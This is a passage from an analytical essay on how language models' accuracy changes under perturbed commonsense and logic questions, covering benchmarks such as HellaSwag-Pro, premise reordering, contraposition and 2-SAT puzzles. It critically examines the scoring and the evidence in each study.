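### When the usual answer is wrong

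*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of changes. The researchers started with 1,600 questions in English and Chinese that ask for the best continuation of a short scene, and made seven variants of each. In one scene, a woman walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs it. The right continuation is that she lifts it over her head.

| Variant | What happens to the barbell question | How hard models found it |
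|---|---|---|
| Restatement | New words describe the scene and the right option | Easy |
| Cause | The question asks why she lifts the weight | Easy |
| Ordering | The model puts the sentences in order | Easy |
| Reversal | The model infers the scene from the ending | Harder |
| No valid option | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout, so "none of the above" is right | Harder |
| New scenario | She changes her mind about lifting, so another ending is right | Very hard |
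| Negation | The question asks what she will *not* do | Hardest |

Only restatement is a surface perturbation. The others change the reasoning or the answer, but this didn't make the questions harder for people, whose accuracy was 96.0% on the originals and 96.9% on the variants. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.1% on the variants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 90.2% to 73.1%, and Llama3-70B's from 69.1% to 45.0%.

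For almost all the models, the new scenarios and negations together caused more than half of the loss. Word associations explain the errors on the new scenarios better than missing knowledge does, because the text states that the woman changes her mind. Someone who grips a barbell usually lifts it, and a model that relies on this pattern will choose the lift anyway.

The scoring makes the negation results hard to interpret, although they look like even stronger evidence. Average accuracy was 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must have systematically preferred wrong options. For the open models, a program chose the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability. In the barbell example, the correct answer is that the woman will not swing and land in her own arms. That is true but a strange thing to write, since people usually deny only things that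 someone might expect. A model could therefore interpret "not" correctly and still assign that sentence a low probability.

When the open models were given three solved examples and wrote out their reasoning in English, their average accuracy on all the variants rose from 45% to 65%. Both the scoring and the prompt had changed, so the gain doesn't show which one had lowered their accuracy. But probability scoring can't explain GPT-4o's 14-point loss, because it was used only for the open models.

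The good results on restatements are also limited evidence of robustness, because the English questions come from *HellaSwag*, which has known faults. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that Chizhov and colleagues found models can often select the same ending when the scene is replaced with irrelevant text. Rewording the scene is unlikely to change a model's answer if the model makes little use of the scene.

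Li and colleagues could have tested whether similar options make questions fragile, but they did not. To make the Chinese questions harder, they had one model rewrite wrong options until these misled other models, and people then removed any that were too hard for humans. This replaced 2,451 items. Perturbing the questions before and after that step would have shown whether more similar options make performance fall further. The researchers acknowledge that they did not investigate why performance declined.

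### What do newer tests add?

Newer models still make mistakes that look like misplaced associations. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers designed to expose such mistakes. One was "Should I walk or drive my rental car to the return lot?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too, though walking may seem sensible for a short trip. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 39.7%.

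Tang asked each question ten times in the same words. Even for the top models, consistency was 6 to 16 points lower than accuracy. Some commonsense answers therefore vary even when the question stays the same. Tests that run each version only once, as Brittlebench did, can't separate this variation from sensitivity to wording.

Paraphrasing can also make answers to factual and mathematical questions unstable, so the problem isn't specific to commonsense questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of both kinds. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but the share of questions that models answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others reached more than 23%. Models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but didn't always retrieve it. The same could happen with everyday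 knowledge.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy. They started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The benchmark groups the questions into 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

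The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Much of this drop follows from requiring several right answers, so it overstates how sensitive the models are to small changes. A model with an independent 97% chance on each of four questions would get all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the test requires more than four right answers, chance errors would lower the figure further.

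Very little of this result concerns commonsense. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, in tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Only 16 of the 544 questions, which make up four families, are classed as commonsense and physical reasoning. A model that failed all four families and passed the rest would still score 97%. The benchmark is good evidence that strong models occasionally get easy questions wrong, but it can't show whether commonsense questions are more fragile than others.

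### Which explanation fits the differences between datasets?

RUPBench allows a rough check because GPT-4o lost very little of its accuracy on PIQA and Cosmos QA but around 15% of it on QASC and RiddleSense.

Missing knowledge can't explain this spread by itself, because it should have made all four datasets fragile.

Question length is a better explanation, since a riddle lacks the extra context that Cosmos QA's passages may provide. One RiddleSense question asks what is always slow to come but never actually happens, and if "never" becomes unreadable, the best clue is lost. QASC's questions are also short, but so are those in PIQA and CommonsenseQA, where GPT-4o's losses were small.

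There is only weak evidence that commonsense questions with more answer options are more fragile. PIQA has two options per question, RiddleSense five and QASC eight. Across the eight multiple-choice commonsense datasets, the correlation between the number of options and PDR is 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Llama3-70B. With chance-corrected drops, the correlations fall to 0.34 and 0.23, which could easily be due to chance with only eight datasets. The number of options is also a poor measure of how similar they are, and two nearly identical options may be harder to tell apart than eight very different ones.

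Word associations could explain the losses on RiddleSense, since riddles are often written to suggest a wrong answer, but they don't explain the result on PIQA. Wang and Zhao describe PIQA as favouring atypical solutions, so a model that relied on familiar patterns should have struggled there.

PIQA's results make more sense if the perturbations left its options unchanged, and the examples that Wang and Zhao published show changes only to the question text. Each option describes a way to reach a goal, so the two options contain much of the information needed to choose between them. A model might therefore choose correctly even if the goal were barely legible. In RiddleSense, by contrast, the options are usually just a word or two, so damage to the riddle affects nearly all the information the model has.

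This might also resolve a conflict between studies. Zhu and colleagues found that typos alone greatly reduced accuracy on PIQA, but RUPBench's average loss is too small to include such a large effect unless other perturbations raised accuracy. If Zhu and colleagues also added typos to the answer options, both results could be right.

I consider this a promising guess because the pattern was found after looking at the results. CommonsenseQA is an exception, since its questions and options are short but GPT-4o's performance drops only slightly. A proper test would put the same number of typos in the question, the options or both, then repeat this with longer versions of each question and with wrong options that are closer to the right answer. If intact text protects a model, typos should reduce performance most when they are in the options on PIQA and in the riddle on RiddleSense.

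## Are logical tasks robust, or only to the changes usually tested?

Logical tasks look robust partly because researchers have mostly tested them with typos, rewording and irrelevant sentences. Models can lose much more accuracy when the order of the premises or the form of a rule changes, even when the correct answer stays the same. However, some of the largest reported losses come from changes that also altered the correct answer, or from how researchers scored the results.

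### Why logical questions might be robust

There are good reasons to expect logical questions to survive surface perturbations. The premises are in the text, often in passages long enough for a model to work out a damaged word from context. The words that express the logic, such as "if", "not" and "all", are among the most common in the language. A model is also less likely to use an irrelevant sentence when there is no calculation to add it to.

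Some experiments support this. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on ProverQA, a set of generated logic problems. Each prompt contained eight solved examples. They added irrelevant facts to these examples and shuffled their premises, but kept the solutions correct. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems.

| Model | No examples (%) | Clean examples (%) | All examples changed (%) |
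|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |

The two newest models in the table lost less than 2% of their accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B lost about 10%. But the perturbations changed only the examples, not the question the model had to answer. Gemma-4-31B did slightly better with no examples, so perturbing them could hardly have lowered its accuracy much.

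*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a more direct test from 2025. The researchers put irrelevant sentences in front of 520 yes/no questions from LogicBench, which covers nine patterns of inference. The sentences came from Wikipedia, another logic dataset or a list of truisms such as "True is not false". The average accuracy of seven models stayed between 73% and 74%, with or without a chain of thought.

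The prompt gave the models some help by warning them about irrelevant text and including it in two of its three solved examples. Their accuracy also had little room to fall, because the correct answer was "no" for 340 of the 520 questions, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 65%.

### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

A small puzzle can show how changes to the logic differ. It has three rules:

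1. If the alarm rings, the guard wakes.
2. If the guard wakes, the lights go on.
3. If the lights go on, the dog barks.

The alarm rings. Does the dog bark?

| Change | What the text now contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rules 1, 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Reordering | Rules 3, 1 and 2, in that order | Yes |
| Contraposition | Rule 2 becomes "If the lights do not go on, the guard has not woken" | Yes |
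| Deletion | Rules 1 and 3 only | Impossible to tell |
| Negation | Rule 3 becomes "If the lights go on, the dog does not bark" | No |

All of these are structural perturbations, but a wrong answer indicates different problems in different rows. A model that fails after reordering or contraposition is too sensitive to the puzzle's form, while one that still answers "yes" after deletion or negation is not sensitive enough to its content. In the second case, the model may have memorized the original, relied on what usually happens or overlooked the edit.

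A fair test therefore needs both kinds of change.

### Does the order of the premises matter?

The order of premises doesn't affect what follows from them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested whether it affects how well models reason. They generated problems with rules like those in the guard puzzle, but with made-up words such as "dax" and "wozz". Each proof needed 4 to 12 rules. Every conclusion was true, so they counted an answer as correct only if each step of the proof was valid.

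They used Kendall's tau (τ) to compare each order with the order in which a proof uses the rules. Tau is the number of pairs of rules in proof order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the reordered guard puzzle, rule 3 comes before rules 1 and 2, but rule 1 still comes before rule 2, so τ = (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −1/3.

The next table shows the share of valid proofs for problems that needed 12 rules and contained no irrelevant ones.

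| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo (%) | PaLM 2-L (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof order (τ = 1) | 96.5 | 88.0 |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| τ = 0 | 82.0 | 65.5 |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5 | 59.5 |
| Exact reverse (τ = −1) | 84.0 | 57.5 |

PaLM 2-L and GPT-4-turbo both did best when the rules were listed in the order they could be applied, called proof order. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from proof order, while GPT-4-turbo coped better with a full reversal than with light shuffling. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored only 30% and 16.5% in proof order and almost zero otherwise. Adding irrelevant rules increased the effect of order.

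The most common mistake was to invent a fact. In the reordered guard puzzle, the first rule is about the lights, but nothing has yet established that they are on. A model that works through the rules as listed may write that the lights are on and conclude that the dog barks, reaching the right conclusion through an invalid proof. This mistake invalidated 1.5% of GPT-4-turbo's proofs when the rules were in proof order and 10% to 12.5% when they were in other orders.

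Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 GSM8K arithmetic problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, a PDR of 10%, and PaLM 2-L's fell from 86.4% to 79.5%, a PDR of 8%. On the 12-rule logic problems, the two models' PDRs averaged 16% and 24% across the three shuffled orders between proof order and exact reverse. In this rough comparison, logic is more fragile than arithmetic, the opposite of what RUPBench found.

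The comparison isn't entirely fair. The logic problems started in the best possible order, needed more steps and required a valid proof, whereas the arithmetic problems only required a correct answer. On the other hand, the researchers reordered the arithmetic problems by searching for orders that made a model fail, which probably made the arithmetic losses larger.

### What happens when a rule takes an equivalent form?

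Contraposition turns "If P, then Q" into the equivalent "If not Q, then not P". After this change to rule 2 of the guard puzzle, the solver needs an extra reasoning step. If the lights had not gone on, the guard would not have woken. But the guard did wake, because the alarm rang, so the lights must have gone on.

Contraposition can also make a question easier. One ReClor question states that people without keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and that people who can't use a computer can't write essays on a word processor. The correct option is that anyone who can write essays on a word processor has some keyboarding skills. To find it, a reader has to take the contrapositive of both rules. If the question had stated the contrapositives, the reader could have simply chained them together. Equivalent questions are therefore not always equally hard, so some loss of accuracy after a rewrite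 doesn't show that a model has misunderstood logic.

An early benchmark, *RobustLR* (2022), found that contraposition lowered the performance of models trained for deduction by about 20%. Rewrites that spread a rule over several parts lowered it less. In December 2025, Bao and Fu reported in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation* that small models handled most single rewrites well. Stacking two to five rewrites had no effect on one model and very little on another. But a later version of the work, *Conflict-Aware Fusion* by Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), reports that Qwen2's accuracy fell from 100% to 64.5% on stacked rewrites. All their problems come from a single template, so these results may not extend to other puzzles.

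Stronger models have trouble too. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B in October 2026. They used three kinds of rewrite, which would change rule 2 of the guard puzzle roughly as follows:

- **Material implication:** "Either the guard does not wake, or the lights go on."
- **Double negation:** "If it is not true that the guard does not wake, the lights go on."
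- **De Morgan's laws:** "It is not true that the guard wakes and the lights stay off" (from the "either/or" version).

When the researchers picked a rewrite at random for each step, accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. Between 21% and 37.5% of answers changed, about 20 points more than when the models answered the original questions again. Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

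The rewritten rules are also harder to read, which could explain the drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing two rewritten versions of the same problems, which should be about equally hard. Qwen's answers still differed on 19.2% of the problems. For o3, 12.5% of answers changed from right to wrong between two such versions, and 10.8% changed from wrong to right. If the second version were harder, most of the changes should have been new errors.

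This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the only cause, but it probably overstates the effect of form. Qwen's answers varied at random only 2.6% of the time, but that was measured on the original questions. A model is more often unsure on harder questions, so its answers would probably change more often even with the same wording. Asking each rewritten question twice would show how much of the 19.2% is random.

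### When the correct answer changes

The LogicBench study also inserted a "not" into a premise, so that a text might state that all men are immortal. This reversed the correct answer, and average accuracy was 12 to 13 points lower than on the original questions. The paper suggests that models may be unable to set aside what they already know, or may have memorized the answers.

A simpler explanation may be that the mix of correct answers changed. Most of the original questions had the answer "no", but the researchers balanced the 160 altered questions between "yes" and "no". A model that always answered "no" would fall from 65% to 50% accuracy, a bigger drop than the one they found. We don't know how strongly the models favoured "no", so the inserted "not" may have caused most of the loss or very little of it.

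Bao, Fu and Witbrock found a similar problem when they deleted rules. Small models kept perfect scores without a redundant rule, but scored only 25% to 29.5% without an essential one. By contrast, GPT-4o scored 78.9% on the original problems and 81.8% without an essential rule.

When the researchers added a contradiction, the small models scored zero, but much of this result comes from the scoring. A problem counted as solved only if the model got all its questions right, and the researchers decided that every answer should be "false" once the premises conflict. This is only one possible convention, since in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

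GPT-4o matched the convention on 56% of such questions. In one case, the premises were "A implies B", "A" and "not B". The model identified the conflict but still concluded B. A careful reasoner should probably have stopped at the conflict, but the model's inference was valid because B follows from the first two premises.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) compared the two kinds of change more carefully. They translated logic problems into symbols, changed one operator (such as "or" to "and", or "less than" to "greater than"), and used a solver to check whether the correct answer had changed. A language model then translated the edited statement back into English. The table shows how much the models' accuracy changed on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, and on a set of ordering puzzles.

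| Model | FOLIO: same answer (points) | FOLIO: new answer (points) | Ordering: same answer (points) | Ordering: new answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | +2.8 | −13.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | +3.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | −4.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | +3.1 | −8.2 |

Edits that kept the correct answer the same did little harm, but edits that changed it usually did much more. This could mean that models remember the original answers. To check, Thatikonda and colleagues counted how often the models still gave the original answer after an edit had made it wrong. On FOLIO, the models did so 16% to 42% of the time.

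Models would sometimes give the old answer even if they hadn't memorized it. FOLIO has three possible answers, so a model that guesses wrongly will pick the old one about half the time. Gemma3-27B probably got around 40% of the edited problems wrong, so guessing would explain a rate of about 20%, compared with the observed 27.5%. For Qwen3-4B, guessing would explain the whole rate. So there is some evidence of memorized answers, but it is weaker than the raw percentages suggest.

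Overall accuracy can understate the effect of edits that keep the correct answer the same. Gemma3-27B's accuracy on FOLIO was 81.2% originally and 82.1% after two such edits, but the researchers reused the original result for any problem that allowed no second edit. Their percentages imply that only 26 of the 117 problems allowed one, and 27% of the results on those 26 changed between right and wrong.

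### Changing the answer options

Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, left the premises alone and changed the options. In their ReClor-plus and LogiQA-plus datasets, they shuffled the four options, replaced the correct one with "none of the other options is correct", or did both. The question also told the model that there might be no correct answer. They did the same with LogiQA2.0. These were GPT-4's accuracies:

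| Dataset | Original (%) | Shuffled (%) | Correct option replaced (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 87.4 | 84.1 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| LogiQA | 43.2 | 52.8 | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| LogiQA2.0 | 52.3 | 26.2 | 17.3 | 16.9 |

GPT-4's accuracy on ReClor barely changed when the answer options were shuffled, but it fell far below chance when the correct option was missing. The model must have been choosing options because they looked plausible. Bao and colleagues suspect that it had seen ReClor in training and had not learned to reason generally.

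The replacement results are hard to interpret, though. Admission tests often ask which option *most* weakens or supports an argument, so removing the best option may make the second-best one a defensible answer. To choose "none" with confidence, a model has to reject three options outright, which is a different task from finding the best of four. Li and colleagues found that a similar change also made commonsense questions harder, so this weakness isn't specific to logic.

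The LogiQA results also look odd. Shuffling raised GPT-4's accuracy by almost 10 points on one version of the dataset and halved it on the other. With both changes applied together, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each had identical scores on the two versions, which suggests a copying error. The ReClor results are more believable, but the model tested is now several years old.

### A puzzle with an exact check

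*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses 2-SAT puzzles because a computer can check the answers exactly, whereas the right answer to an exam question can be disputed. Each puzzle is a list of two-part constraints, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team", and the model must decide whether all of them can hold at once. If it answers "yes", it must also give a solution.

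The researchers tested seven public models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, and studied four of them in more detail. They made several changes that should not affect the answer:

- **Order:** Shuffling the constraints significantly changed performance on all four types of puzzle. It improved results on one type, perhaps because the original order grouped constraints in a misleading way.
- **Irrelevant constraints:** Adding constraints about unrelated people or objects lowered performance on three of the four types.
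- **Repetition:** A list of 50 constraints plus a copy with new names was about as hard as 100 different constraints. The models rarely noticed the repetition.
- **Wording:** Six fixed phrasings, about teams, letters, doors and so on, gave similar results. When a language model turned each constraint into a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 points.

The story result matters because it involves rewording, a surface change that logical tasks supposedly withstand. A second program checked whether each paragraph preserved its constraint, and 95.4% passed at the first attempt. The models probably struggled to extract the constraints from longer, less direct text. This suggests that logical tasks are robust partly because of how they state their premises, and that they become less robust when the premises are harder to find.

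The effect of irrelevant constraints also helps explain why noise did so little harm on LogicBench. The noise there consisted of facts from Wikipedia, which are easy to set aside, while an irrelevant constraint looks just like the relevant ones.

Yes/no scores would have hidden much of the models' weakness. On solvable puzzles of one type with 50 constraints, GPT-OSS-120B always answered correctly that a solution existed, but gave a valid one only 8.3% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B answered that a solution existed for 88.3% of the unsolvable puzzles. A model with this bias can keep a high yes/no score on solvable puzzles however much someone alters them.

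### Do structure and training protect logical tasks?

Wang and Zhao suggested that logical tasks resist perturbations because of their structure and extensive training data. If structure were enough, changing what the premises are about shouldn't affect performance. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested this on 81 FOLIO problems whose original nouns had been replaced with implausible ones, much like changing "All dogs are mammals" to "All teapots are mammals". The new nouns didn't change the correct answers.

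The researchers compared direct answers, chain-of-thought reasoning, and a solver-based method in which the model only translates the problem into symbols and a theorem prover does the reasoning.

| Model | Direct: original → implausible (%) | Chain of thought: original → implausible (%) | Solver: original → implausible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 85.2 → 44.4 | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
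| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 → 48.1 | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0 → 65.4 | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.6 → 81.5 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

All five models did much worse on implausible content when they answered directly, without a chain of thought, so a task's logical structure alone did little to keep them accurate. A chain of thought removed most of the loss for three of the five. RUPBench also required models to answer logical questions directly, but its perturbations left the subject matter familiar.

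Implausible sentences lowered accuracy by at most five points when models only translated them for a solver, so the larger losses in direct answers probably came from the inference. In the LogicBench study, by contrast, irrelevant sentences hardly affected models that reasoned in ordinary language, but lowered the accuracy of a solver-based method by 4 to 11 points, largely because the models produced translations that the solver couldn't read.

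Unfamiliar content doesn't always hurt performance. GPT-4-turbo proved 96.5% of the conclusions about "dax" and "wozz" when the rules were in a convenient order. These nonsense words don't conflict with anything the model has learned, whereas a claim about teapots does. The implausible nouns may therefore have hurt performance by contradicting everyday knowledge, by making memorized answers useless, or both.

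The usual logical datasets may also measure more than logic. *DivLogicEval* (2025) points out that commonsense knowledge can help with ReClor and LogiQA, so it is unclear whether a higher score reflects better logic. Its own questions have counterintuitive content to keep commonsense knowledge from helping. Yu and colleagues had already divided ReClor's test questions into an easy set, which models could often answer from the options alone, and a hard set, on which the models of 2020 struggled. If familiar content helps a model answer, a few typos in the premises may do little damage, and the task will look robust for reasons other than logic.

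The evidence on training is more favourable to Wang and Zhao, but it suggests that the protection training gives is narrow. Bao, Fu and Witbrock trained a model until it solved every problem in the original wording, but its accuracy was only 32.7% when they rewrote the rules with De Morgan's laws. Further training on equivalent versions raised accuracy on rewritten problems from 74.1% to 99.9%.

But the model had learned from that training to give the same answer whenever the form of a problem changed, and it now often did so when the answer should have changed. Its score for detecting such changes fell from 100% to 47%. A final stage of training, which rewarded the model for agreeing with a solver, fixed both problems on this benchmark. Recognizing equivalent problems and noticing real differences are thus separate skills, and training a model on one can weaken the other.

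It is also unclear whether models have seen more logic than arithmetic in training. Bao and colleagues claim that good data on logical reasoning is scarce on the internet. They take GPT-4's results as a sign that its training data included ReClor and LogiQA but not the newer LogiQA2.0. Yet GPT-4 scored higher on the original questions in LogiQA2.0 than on those in LogiQA, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorized LogiQA.

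### Are current models still vulnerable?

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest closed models tested are o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both from 2025. Qiu and colleagues tested more recent open models, but left the questions themselves unchanged.

The losses are probably smaller now, since stronger models handle distractors and typos in arithmetic better. Chen and colleagues also found that weaker models were more sensitive to the order of premises. But o3's results suggest that equivalent rewrites can still hurt the performance of a model that reasons at length. Researchers could test whether this is still true by giving current models the rewritten and reordered problems, repeating each version several times, and including edits that change the correct answer.
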